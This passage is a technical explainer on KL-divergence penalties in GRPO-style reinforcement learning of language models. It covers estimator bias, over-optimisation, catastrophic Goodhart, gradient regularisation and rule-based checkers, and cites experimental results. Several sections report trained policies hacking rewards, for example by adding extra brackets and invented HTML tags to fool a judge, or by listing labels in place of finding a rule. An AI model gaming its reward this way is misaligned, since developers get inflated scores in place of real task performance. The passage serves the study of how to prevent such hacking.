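The penalty is weakest in groups whose scores barely differ. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers scored 1 and 0, σ is 0.5 and a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02. In the earlier group of four wrong solutions with nearly equal scores, σ is 0.017 and the same β acts like 0.0007. Score differences in groups like this one are the most likely to be scoring errors.

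This is only an approximation, because σ changes as the policy changes. In the example, σ falls to about 0.02 once 96% of the solutions are correct and 4% are hacks, so a β of 0.04 acts like 0.0008. The penalty therefore weakens when the hack is the main remaining way to raise the score.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, treat the problem more carefully. They look for *stationary* policies, which GRPO would leave unchanged, and let σ depend on the policy. They ignore clipping, which is reasonable if each update is small. For very large groups, a stationary policy satisfies

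$$\pi(y)\left(1-\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\beta\,\sigma}\right)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $\bar r$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores under the policy itself. They call βσ an "effective regularisation constant" and note that it shrinks as the policy concentrates on one output. So the approximation gets the role of σ right. But the equation contains no exponential, which means that GRPO also departs from the ideal in some other way. The reason is how it estimates the KL divergence.

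### Two ways to estimate the divergence

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible solution, so training estimates it from the sampled tokens. The two most common estimators are

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}$$

where π and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are now the two policies' probabilities for the sampled token. Suppose the reference policy starts a sentence with "Clearly" 10% of the time and the trained policy does so 20% of the time:

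| Next token | Reference | Policy | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clearly" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Anything else | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.118 | 0.007 |
| Average over the policy's choices | | | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Both estimators average to the true divergence, 0.044. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less from token to token. This makes k3 look like the better choice, and Shao and colleagues used it in GRPO.

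An estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. When the policy becomes more likely to generate "Clearly", the divergence changes both because the log ratios change and because the policy samples that word more often. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that if a developer adds the estimate to the training loss and lets the software differentiate it, the resulting gradient leaves out the change in how often the policy samples each token.

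For k1, the remaining part is zero on average. In the example, raising the probability of "Clearly" increases its k1 at a rate of 1/0.2 and lowers the other k1 at a rate of 1/0.8. Weighting each rate by how often its case occurs gives 0.2/0.2 − 0.8/0.8 = 0. The penalty appears in the code and logs, but on average it doesn't hold the policy back.

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as a fixed number, before computing the update. Reinforcement learning already accounts for the sampling, because it is designed to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. With k1 in the reward, "Clearly" loses 0.693β and the alternatives gain 0.118β. The difference, 0.811β, equals the rate at which the true penalty grows as the probability of "Clearly" rises.

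*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares all four combinations. Here, a gradient is unbiased if it equals, on average, the true gradient of the KL divergence between whole outputs, summed over their tokens.

| Estimator and place | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
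| k3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The "Clearly" example shows how bad the bias can be. If the policy's probability of "Clearly" has fallen to 5%, a penalty should push it back towards 10%. But k3 is 0.307 for "Clearly" and 0.001 for everything else, so subtracting it from the reward discourages the word further.

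### What GRPO's version penalises

With k3 in the loss, the gradient has the right sign but belongs to a different penalty. Tang and Munos, Vojnovic and Yun, and Shah and colleagues all find that it is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with Shah and colleagues finding this at the token level. Papers disagree about which direction to call "reverse", so it is safer to check the order of the policies than to rely on the name.

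The swap weakens the pressure against hacks that have become more likely. Under the intended penalty, the pressure against an output grows with $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so a hack whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.5 meets a pressure of log 500, or 6.2. Under GRPO's penalty, the pressure is $1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, which never exceeds 1. (Both expressions leave out a constant that affects all outputs equally.) GRPO's penalty is the stronger one when an output becomes less likely, because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ grows without limit as the policy stops writing something it used to write. GRPO's penalty therefore mainly stops the policy from dropping old outputs, including old mistakes, and does little to stop a new output from taking over.

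Tang and Munos give the optimal policy for the swapped penalty as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same formula and proves that if the best-scoring output beats all others by at least Δ, the others together keep at most a share of β/Δ. In the worked example with β = 0.04, this leaves at least 60% for the hack, even if the reference policy wrote it only once in a billion attempts.

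Putting the worked example into both formulas shows how far each departure moves the optimum:

| β | Hack's share, intended penalty | With k3 in the loss | With k3 in the loss and division by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 25% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The last column uses the stationary policies of Vojnovic and Yun. They prove that when a question has only two possible answers and groups are very large, the higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$. At β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library when they wrote, this bound is 99.8%. The bound holds however small the answer's lead in score is and however rare the answer was at first, as long as the reference policy sometimes gave it. They conclude that at such values of β the outcome may mostly reflect the reward.

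These figures assume unlimited training time and treat each solution as a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens. A real run may stop long before then, and it must sample the hack before it can learn it. A group of 64 outputs from the reference policy has only a 6% chance of containing the hack. DeepSeekMath improved accuracy using k3 in the loss with β = 0.04, which shows that a single run can succeed with a weak penalty.

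Both departures are simple to fix. Vojnovic and Yun show that multiplying k3 by the probability ratio, which GRPO already applies to the advantage, restores the intended KL divergence. Also dropping the division by σ restores an objective like the ideal one. According to Fontana and colleagues, the version of GRPO used for DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies k3 by this ratio.

Another option is the estimator k2, which is half the square of k1. Its average does not equal the KL divergence, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both show that it gives the correct gradient for each token when placed in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes using k3 for the reported value and k2 for the gradient.

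Shao and colleagues put the penalty in the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. If the penalty is instead subtracted from the reward before normalisation, GRPO divides both the score and the penalty by σ, so the balance between them no longer depends on σ. But when all the scores in a group are equal, only the penalties differ, and normalisation amplifies them however small β is, as it did with the format reward in groups of wrong answers. Putting k1 in the reward is safer with a method that doesn't divide by σ.

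### Do the differences matter in practice?

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems with values of β from 0.05 to 1. They used RLOO, which does not divide by σ, with five solutions per problem.

With k1 in the loss, training should look like training without a penalty, and it did in the stable Qwen runs. Other runs became unstable, including those of the Llama model at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term still adds noise even though it averages to zero. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a more severe case in a diffusion language model, where the KL estimate fell far below zero and the policy drifted without restraint. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so a clearly negative average in the logs is a warning sign.

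With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. The other two combinations trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave the better models. The table shows its relative improvement over k3 in the loss at β = 0.05:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

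A further test with Qwen at β = 0.1 used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives an unbiased gradient for either estimator. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, and the k3 version did best on the science tests. This suggests that k3 in the loss alone does worse because of its gradient, not because k3 is a poor estimate of the KL divergence.

It is less clear that the better gradient itself produced the better models. In these experiments, a larger β consistently lowered accuracy, and the same β may restrain the policy more with one penalty than with another. Part of the advantage of k1 in the reward could therefore come from restraining the policy less. Shah and colleagues also measured the trained policies' entropy and their KL divergence in the swapped direction, but could not explain the gap with either.

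Tang and Munos made a fairer comparison by plotting the reward against the KL divergence reached. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave nearly the same curve. They suspect this is because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL are almost equal. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models start far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence while k3 in the loss barely reduced it.

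Hacking a reward model tends to take a policy far from its reference, so the choice of estimator may matter more when hacking occurs than in ordinary training on mathematics. Neither paper tested this. Both used rewards that check the final answer by rule, which gave the policy little to exploit.

### Averaging over tokens

GRPO divides both the advantage term and the KL penalty by the length of each output, so the penalty is no weaker relative to the score in a long solution than in a short one. However, each token's drift from the reference model counts for less in a long solution.

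The averaging also makes the KL in the logs look small. An average of 0.05 per token adds up to 20 over a 400-token solution. Comparing a GRPO run with the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022 requires the total KL over each whole output.

Tang and Munos describe another drawback of penalising tokens separately. The first word of a solution can commit the policy to a continuation that the reference policy would hardly ever produce. A penalty in the loss penalises that word only for the change in its own probability, not for the divergence that follows from it. Putting the total penalty for the whole output into the reward penalises the first word for that later divergence too. In the imitation experiment, gradients that included these later effects reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version.

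Differences in reward scale also make values of β hard to compare between papers. Fontana and colleagues note that the scale matters once there is a KL penalty. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so if a run switches from scores between 0 and 1 to scores between 0 and 100 and keeps the same β, the penalty becomes 100 times weaker relative to the score.

### Why clipping is no substitute

Clipping and the KL penalty both seem to keep the policy from changing too much, but clipping measures change from the policy that generated the current group of answers, while the KL penalty measures it from the reference policy.

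Clipping resets with each batch, so even with a limit of 20% per batch, the probability of a token that begins a hack can rise from 0.001 to more than 0.5 in 35 batches. Clipping slows this rise but does not reverse it. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves further from the reference model, but it sets no hard limit either, because a large enough gain in score can always outweigh it.

Fontana and colleagues point out that the KL penalty generally still applies to a token after clipping has switched off its advantage, because the penalty is outside the clipped part of the objective. They also observe that GRPO-style methods converge when clipping never takes effect, and suggest that clipping may be unnecessary. Many developers have instead removed the penalty. Of the ten group-based methods that Fontana and colleagues compare, five, including DAPO, have no KL penalty, and a sixth replaces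 it with an entropy-based term.

The penalty limits the policy's total distance from its starting point only if the reference policy stays the same. Shao and colleagues also tried an iterative version of GRPO, which replaces the reference policy with the current policy at the start of each round. In the ideal case, two full rounds with the same scores multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which is equivalent to one round with half the β. In the worked example with β = 0.04, the hack's share would be 4% after one round, 33% after two and 86% after three. They also retrained the reward model between rounds on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of the earlier data. This could lower the hack's score before the next round if the new labels mark it as wrong.

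## Does the KL penalty prevent over-optimisation?

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent over-optimisation, but when the scorer is easy to fool, it can determine whether a policy improves or collapses. In one experiment on GSM8K, a policy trained against a language-model judge reached 55.5% accuracy with the penalty and 1.9% without it. When a rule checker replaced the judge, the penalty made almost no difference.

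### Why staying close should help

Developers often train a reward model on outputs sampled from the policy's starting point. The model has seen many examples of such text, but it has to extrapolate when it scores very different text. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the main purpose of the KL penalty in training on human preferences is to limit the damage from reward errors.

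A small KL divergence also limits how common a rare hack can become. Suppose the reference policy writes a hack once in a thousand attempts. The definition of KL then gives the largest share of outputs that the hack can reach:

| Total KL per output | Largest possible share of the hack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 6.9 | 100% |

This protection is soon lost in a long solution, because small per-token drifts can add up to a total KL of 20, which is enough for the policy to use a far rarer hack every time.

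The argument also assumes that the reward model was trained on text similar to the reference policy's. A PRM trained on another model's solutions may already be unreliable on the reference policy's outputs, and keeping the policy close to the reference does not make the PRM more accurate.

### Training with and without the penalty

None of the mathematics studies discussed so far varied β while training a policy on a learned reward and tracking the true reward with an oracle. The closest sweep is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), where the task is summarising Reddit posts. The researchers trained reward models on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, then used Dr. GRPO to train policies against the learned rewards.

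One experiment tested six values of the KL coefficient β, from 0.03 to 0.08, on a policy with 1 billion parameters. With the best value, the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary 62.2% of the time, up from 17.8% before reinforcement learning. A method that regularly replaces the reference policy reached 78.1%, higher than any value of β. The experiment did not include β = 0, so it doesn't show whether the penalty improved on training without one.

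Their other experiments do include runs without a penalty. In the table, the figures for general instructions are win rates against reference answers, and those for GSM8K are test accuracies:

| Task and scorer | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
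| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K, answer judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K, answer judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| GSM8K, rule checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K, rule checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

On the instruction task, GPT-4.1-Nano served as the oracle, both labelling the reward model's training pairs and judging the final policies. On GSM8K, the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given the correct answer and rated correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to inflate its scores by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

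The KL penalty helped in all five comparisons with a learned scorer and in neither comparison with the rule checker. One would expect this if the penalty helps by keeping outputs similar to the text a fallible scorer was trained on.

The evidence from mathematics is limited, though. Ackermann and colleagues used a single untuned β of 0.05 on GSM8K. They ran three seeds only for the smaller policy, where the gain with the judge was small compared with the variation between seeds. Formatting may also explain some of the larger policy's collapse to 1.9%, if the invented tags kept the rule-based test from finding correct answers.

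A weak KL penalty can also fail to prevent over-optimisation. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a 72-billion-parameter judge with a β of 0.01, and the policy still collapsed into producing stock opening phrases.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reached a less favourable result in 2022. They used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, and varied the KL penalty. At any KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping an unpenalised run at that distance.

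Without an oracle for the true reward, developers can't tell which KL coefficient β will make the policy settle near the peak of that reward. The penalty would still be useful to developers who didn't know when to stop training if they didn't also have to choose β.

At the same distance, the penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, raising the proxy score without raising the gold score. This may be because the penalty discourages changes that don't affect the proxy score, so more of the distance comes from changes that raise it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton left the penalty out of their other experiments because of this gap, but they warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

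The instruction-following results above suggest that the penalty does more than stop training early. Ackermann and colleagues chose a stopping point for every run by its win rate, including the runs without a penalty, yet the penalised policies still finished 4 to 9 points ahead. Part of this lead may come from having several values of β to choose from. The choice of algorithm may also matter. PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed that this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. The Dr. GRPO runs lacked this limit because they made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. An explicit penalty may therefore have had more over-optimisation to prevent.

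### How a small KL can hide a huge reward

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a small KL divergence guarantees that a high proxy reward reflects a high true reward. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and their answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every $a>0$,

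$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,P(X>x)=\infty$$

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and change the policy so that it writes outputs scoring above $t$ with probability $c/t$, while otherwise writing as before. These outputs add at least $t\times c/t=c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{score}>t)}$$

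Raising $t$ makes the hack rarer, so the first factor shrinks. The logarithm grows because higher scores are less likely under the reference policy, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than $t$, so the product goes to zero. With a light tail, it need not. The table takes $c=1$ and compares a tail that falls as $t^{-3}$ with one that falls as $e^{-t}$:

| Threshold | Share of outputs above it | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
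|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

The average reward rises by about 1 to 1.5 in every row. In the last row, the heavy-tailed case achieves this by changing one output in a thousand, which adds almost no KL. Choosing a larger $c$ and then a large enough $t$ can make the average reward arbitrarily high and the KL arbitrarily small.

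Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot rise noticeably when the KL is tiny. They use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for the outcome in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward ends up no higher than before training. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

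The theorem requires that the finished text alone determines the reward, which is normally true of language models, but the errors need not be independent of the true reward. However, it shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL-penalised run is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, which could still raise the true reward.

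They are more worried about runs that hold the KL at a fixed target. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its normal outputs, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. At a fixed KL, it can make its hacks more extreme by hacking less often or giving up some quality. Once the average reward is very large, hacking less often reduces the reward a lot while lowering quality reduces it little, so they expect quality to fall.

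### Do bounded scores escape?

The KL penalty prevents catastrophic over-optimisation when the reward model's scores are bounded. If scores lie between 0 and 1, changing one output in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average. This limit applies to reward models that output a probability of correctness, judges that answer yes or no, and the lowest step score from a PRM that outputs probabilities. It does not apply to reward models with an open-ended scale. A sum of step scores is bounded only by the length of the solution, so padding a solution with extra steps can greatly increase its score.

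Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect even when the scores are unbounded. In a group of $G$ outputs, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 7.9 for a group of 64. This limit holds even for an output that scores a million, so GRPO gives little extra reinforcement to ever more extreme scores. An extreme score still harms training, because it dominates the standard deviation and leaves the other 63 outputs with an advantage of about −0.13, whether they are right or wrong. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its advantages have no such limit.

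Bounded scores don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, because a hack only has to score slightly higher than a correct solution.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They then searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

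This is reassuring, but 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and a training run can generate millions. Neither reward model was built for mathematics.

If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on the true reward, and they give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true reward. The scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre outputs whose errors happen to be positive, so selecting for higher scores stops finding better outputs. A mathematical reward model could behave this way if it scored clear proofs and obvious nonsense accurately but vague reasoning erratically.

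### Good changes cost as much as bad ones

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) object in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* that the KL penalty does not depend on whether a solution is correct. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with standard GRPO, a substantial share of its wrong solutions became much more likely than under the reference policy. A penalty strong enough to suppress these would also suppress correct solutions that had become more likely by the same factor.

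They propose multiplying the negative advantage of a wrong solution by

$$1+\alpha\log\!\left(1+\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

where π and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the solution's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, and α sets the strength. (In practice, they average the log ratio over the solution's tokens.) With α = 1, the penalty for a wrong solution that has become 7.4 times as likely grows by a factor of 3.1, while that for a wrong solution whose probability hasn't changed grows by a factor of 1.7. Correct solutions keep their usual advantage.

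This method works only if the scorer can identify the wrong solutions. A successful hack of a learned reward scores above its group's average, so the method treats it as a correct solution and does not constrain it. The ordinary KL penalty is crude, but it does apply to hacks.

### Looking for flat optima instead

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with *gradient regularisation*, which penalises steep slopes in the reward instead of distance from the starting point. If $J(\phi)$ is the expected proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, training maximises

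$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

The second term is the squared length of the gradient, and γ sets its weight. The term favours flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward.

They argue that flatness keeps a reward model accurate. Penalising the gradient steers training towards flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward, so similar outputs should receive similar scores. If similar outputs really are of similar quality, a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one of them, so avoiding steep regions avoids such errors. For example, if adding a strange tag to a wrong answer sends its score from low to high, the reward changes steeply there while the answer's true quality does not.

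They make the third step precise for reward models that learn from comparisons. Such a model predicts the probability that one output is better than another by applying the logistic function $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ to the difference in scores. The *Bradley–Terry loss* measures how badly these predictions fit the true preferences. Let $P$ be the probability that two sampled outputs lie within a distance δ of each other but have scores more than $k$ apart, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which true reward can change with distance. If $k>L\delta$, the loss exceeds that of a perfect reward model by at least

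$$2\,\big(s(k)-s(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

With $k=2$, $L\delta=0.1$ and $P=10\%$, the extra loss is at least 0.025.

The proof of the second step assumes that outputs are points in a continuous space, but text is discrete. The assumption that true quality varies smoothly is also doubtful in mathematics, because changing the last line of the cookie solution from 6 to 8 alters one character and makes a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest measuring distance by meaning instead.

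They also warn that the method may favour a flat region in which the reward model is wrong. This seems to be a danger with group-based training, because once every output in every group uses the same hack and gets full marks, the advantages are zero, so the reward gradient is zero and the region is flat. Gradient regularisation can therefore help only if the path to the hack is steep.

The gradient norm rose when the GSM8K policy began to fool the judge. Policies trained with gradient regularisation beat the KL-penalised ones in all seven comparisons in the table above. When the judge supplied the reward, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 41.0% for the smaller policy and from 55.5% to 67.8% for the larger one. When the reward model supplied it, the two smaller policies gained 1.6 points each and the largest gained 6.4.

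With the rule checker, accuracy was 56.2% and 75.7%, compared with 44.2% and 72.4% under the KL penalty. The problem here was the format rewards, which totalled up to 3 points per output, while a correct answer earned 2. Without regularisation, the smaller policy followed the format almost perfectly but solved fewer problems than the regularised policy, which followed it slightly less well.

In a separate test on MATH with a rule checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 57.6% accuracy with gradient regularisation and 54.8% with ordinary training. After step 250, the ordinarily trained policy got worse on the hardest problems while still improving slightly on the easiest. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as hacking a rule-based reward by concentrating on easy questions. The decline could equally be forgetting, because solving easy problems is part of the intended goal.

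The comparison with the KL penalty isn't entirely fair. On GSM8K, neither β nor γ was tuned, and gradient regularisation used a higher learning rate. The KL estimate was also placed in the loss, as is normal in GRPO. If it was the usual k3 estimator, it would have done little to stop a hack from becoming more common, and a correctly implemented penalty might have done better.

The method adds little computation. It moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again on the same outputs and compares the two gradients. In the MATH experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

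### Resetting the reference policy

Another method, used in iterative GRPO, keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy to the current policy, here usually every 200 steps. In theory, each reset has the same effect as lowering β, so resets should make hacking more likely.

The summarisation experiments contradict this. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 with an ordinary run at β = 0.06, a fifth as strong. After the corresponding number of rounds, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference policy also helped, but less.

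They attribute the difference to the path training takes. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient norm spikes. Once the reward levels off, continued training moves the policy to a flatter region, where the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss is lower. The next reset anchors the policy there, so the next round starts where the reward model is more accurate. Resets take a lot of compute because training must continue well past the point where the reward stops rising.

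The benefit was less consistent on general instructions. Resets did slightly better than a fixed reference policy at 0.5 billion parameters (17.4% against 16.9%) and worse at 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%). At 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, including training the reward model. Resets won only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, whereas gradient regularisation beat the fixed penalty all three times. Resets may therefore depend on having a good anchor to return to.

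### What the penalty costs

When all the rewards in a group are equal, only the KL term affects the update, so it pulls the policy back toward the reference model even on problems the policy has learned to solve every time.

However, removing groups with equal rewards can increase error. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks to produce short sequences and rewarded them only if the whole sequence was right. Removing these groups raised GRPO's final error from 6.3% to 29.7%. In a related test with seven-token sequences, removing the KL term raised the error from 14.5% to 66.6%.

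Kaddour suggests that groups whose samples all receive the same reward help anchor the policy when training makes several updates on the same batch. But the KL term in these experiments measured distance from the policy that generated the batch, so it stabilised individual updates without limiting total drift from the initial model. The rewards were also exact, so the policy had no reward errors to exploit.

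Random scoring errors mostly just slow learning when there is no KL penalty, but with one they also keep the policy closer to the reference model. The policy settles where moving further away would add more penalty than reward, and noise shrinks the gain in reward.

If a reference policy is right 20% of the time and the intended KL penalty has β = 0.2, without division by the standard deviation, the optimal policy under a perfect scorer is right 97% of the time. If the scorer instead accepts 60% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions falls from 1 to 0.3, and the optimal policy's accuracy falls to 53%. With the same scorer and β = 0.04, accuracy would still be 99.8%, so this loss of accuracy matters mainly when the penalty is strong.

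### Why developers set β to zero with rule checkers

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics using GRPO without a KL penalty. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format or length. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 39.0% to 53.6% for the smaller model and from 50.2% to 67.4% for the larger one. DAPO also omits the penalty.

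Chen and colleagues don't argue for this choice, but Ackermann and colleagues attribute the general trend towards dropping the penalty to a wish to let the policy move further from its starting point. They name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as models trained without the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, and Kimi K2 as one whose developers kept it for stability. Using a penalty also requires running the reference policy on every output.

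The choice makes sense with a rule checker, which has no training data for the policy to stray from. On mathematics, a rule checker mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, which doesn't teach the policy to write wrong ones. As further precautions, Chen and colleagues kept only problems for which the majority answer of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, matched the reference answer, which removed many faulty questions and answers. They also made only one update per batch, because two or four had made the policy's outputs lose variety within about 100 steps.

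Dropping the penalty can still be unsafe with a learned reward, because the reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Even adding a fallible judge behind a rule checker can cause problems. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the run that collapsed used this combination without a KL penalty. The researchers did not repeat the run with a penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the collapse or only delayed it.

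## What limits reward hacking besides a KL penalty?

Developers can limit reward hacking by relying less on the learned reward model, by retraining it as the policy changes, or by correcting its scores for known error rates. The evidence is strongest for relying less on it. In one experiment, a small policy solved 31% of GSM8K problems when a process reward model (PRM) supplied the whole reward, and 71% when the PRM scored only the groups in which a rule checker had rejected every solution.

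### Removing the learned scorer

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath with a learned reward in 2024 but used rule checkers for its later R1 model. According to Gupta and Joshi, DeepSeek chose the checkers because they resist hacking. Gupta and Joshi consider this choice sound because wrongly accepted answers tend to do more damage than wrongly rejected ones.

Rule checkers can have exploitable errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. In a logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule for labelling examples, but the checker tested only the labels. Models trained by reinforcement learning listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. With a stricter checker, the proxy and true rewards did not diverge. Such errors are at least easy to fix, because a programmer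 can read the checker's rules and change them.

The main drawback of removing the learned scorer is that a group of solutions produces no training signal if all of them are wrong. *VeriGate* measured how often this happens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, 45.6% of MATH problems produced only zero rewards before training, and 39.9% still did after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%. They were only slightly lower with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

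### Using a PRM only when every solution fails

VeriGate uses a process reward model only when every answer in a group is wrong, and the model's step scores then set the advantages. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the rule checker alone sets the advantages, as in ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are right, the group has no advantages, since the policy has already solved the problem.

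When the PRM takes over, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of the solution, then normalises these sums within the group. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, then

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}$$

Every token in step $j$ gets the advantage $A_{i,j}$. DeepSeekMath normalises the step scores before adding them up, rather than after.

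The researchers prove that the advantages don't change if a hack turns every sum $c$ in a group into $ac+b$, with the same $a > 0$ and $b$ throughout. They present this as protection against a common kind of reward hacking.

The protection is narrower than it sounds. Giving every *step* the same bonus does not give every sum the same bonus, because sums with more steps collect it more often. Suppose a group contains a short and a long solution, and the policy finds a style that adds 0.5 to every step score in both:

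| Solution | Step scores | Sum at first step | Advantage of first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | +1.96 |
| Long | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Short, with bonus | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.57 |
| Long, with bonus | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | +1.56 |

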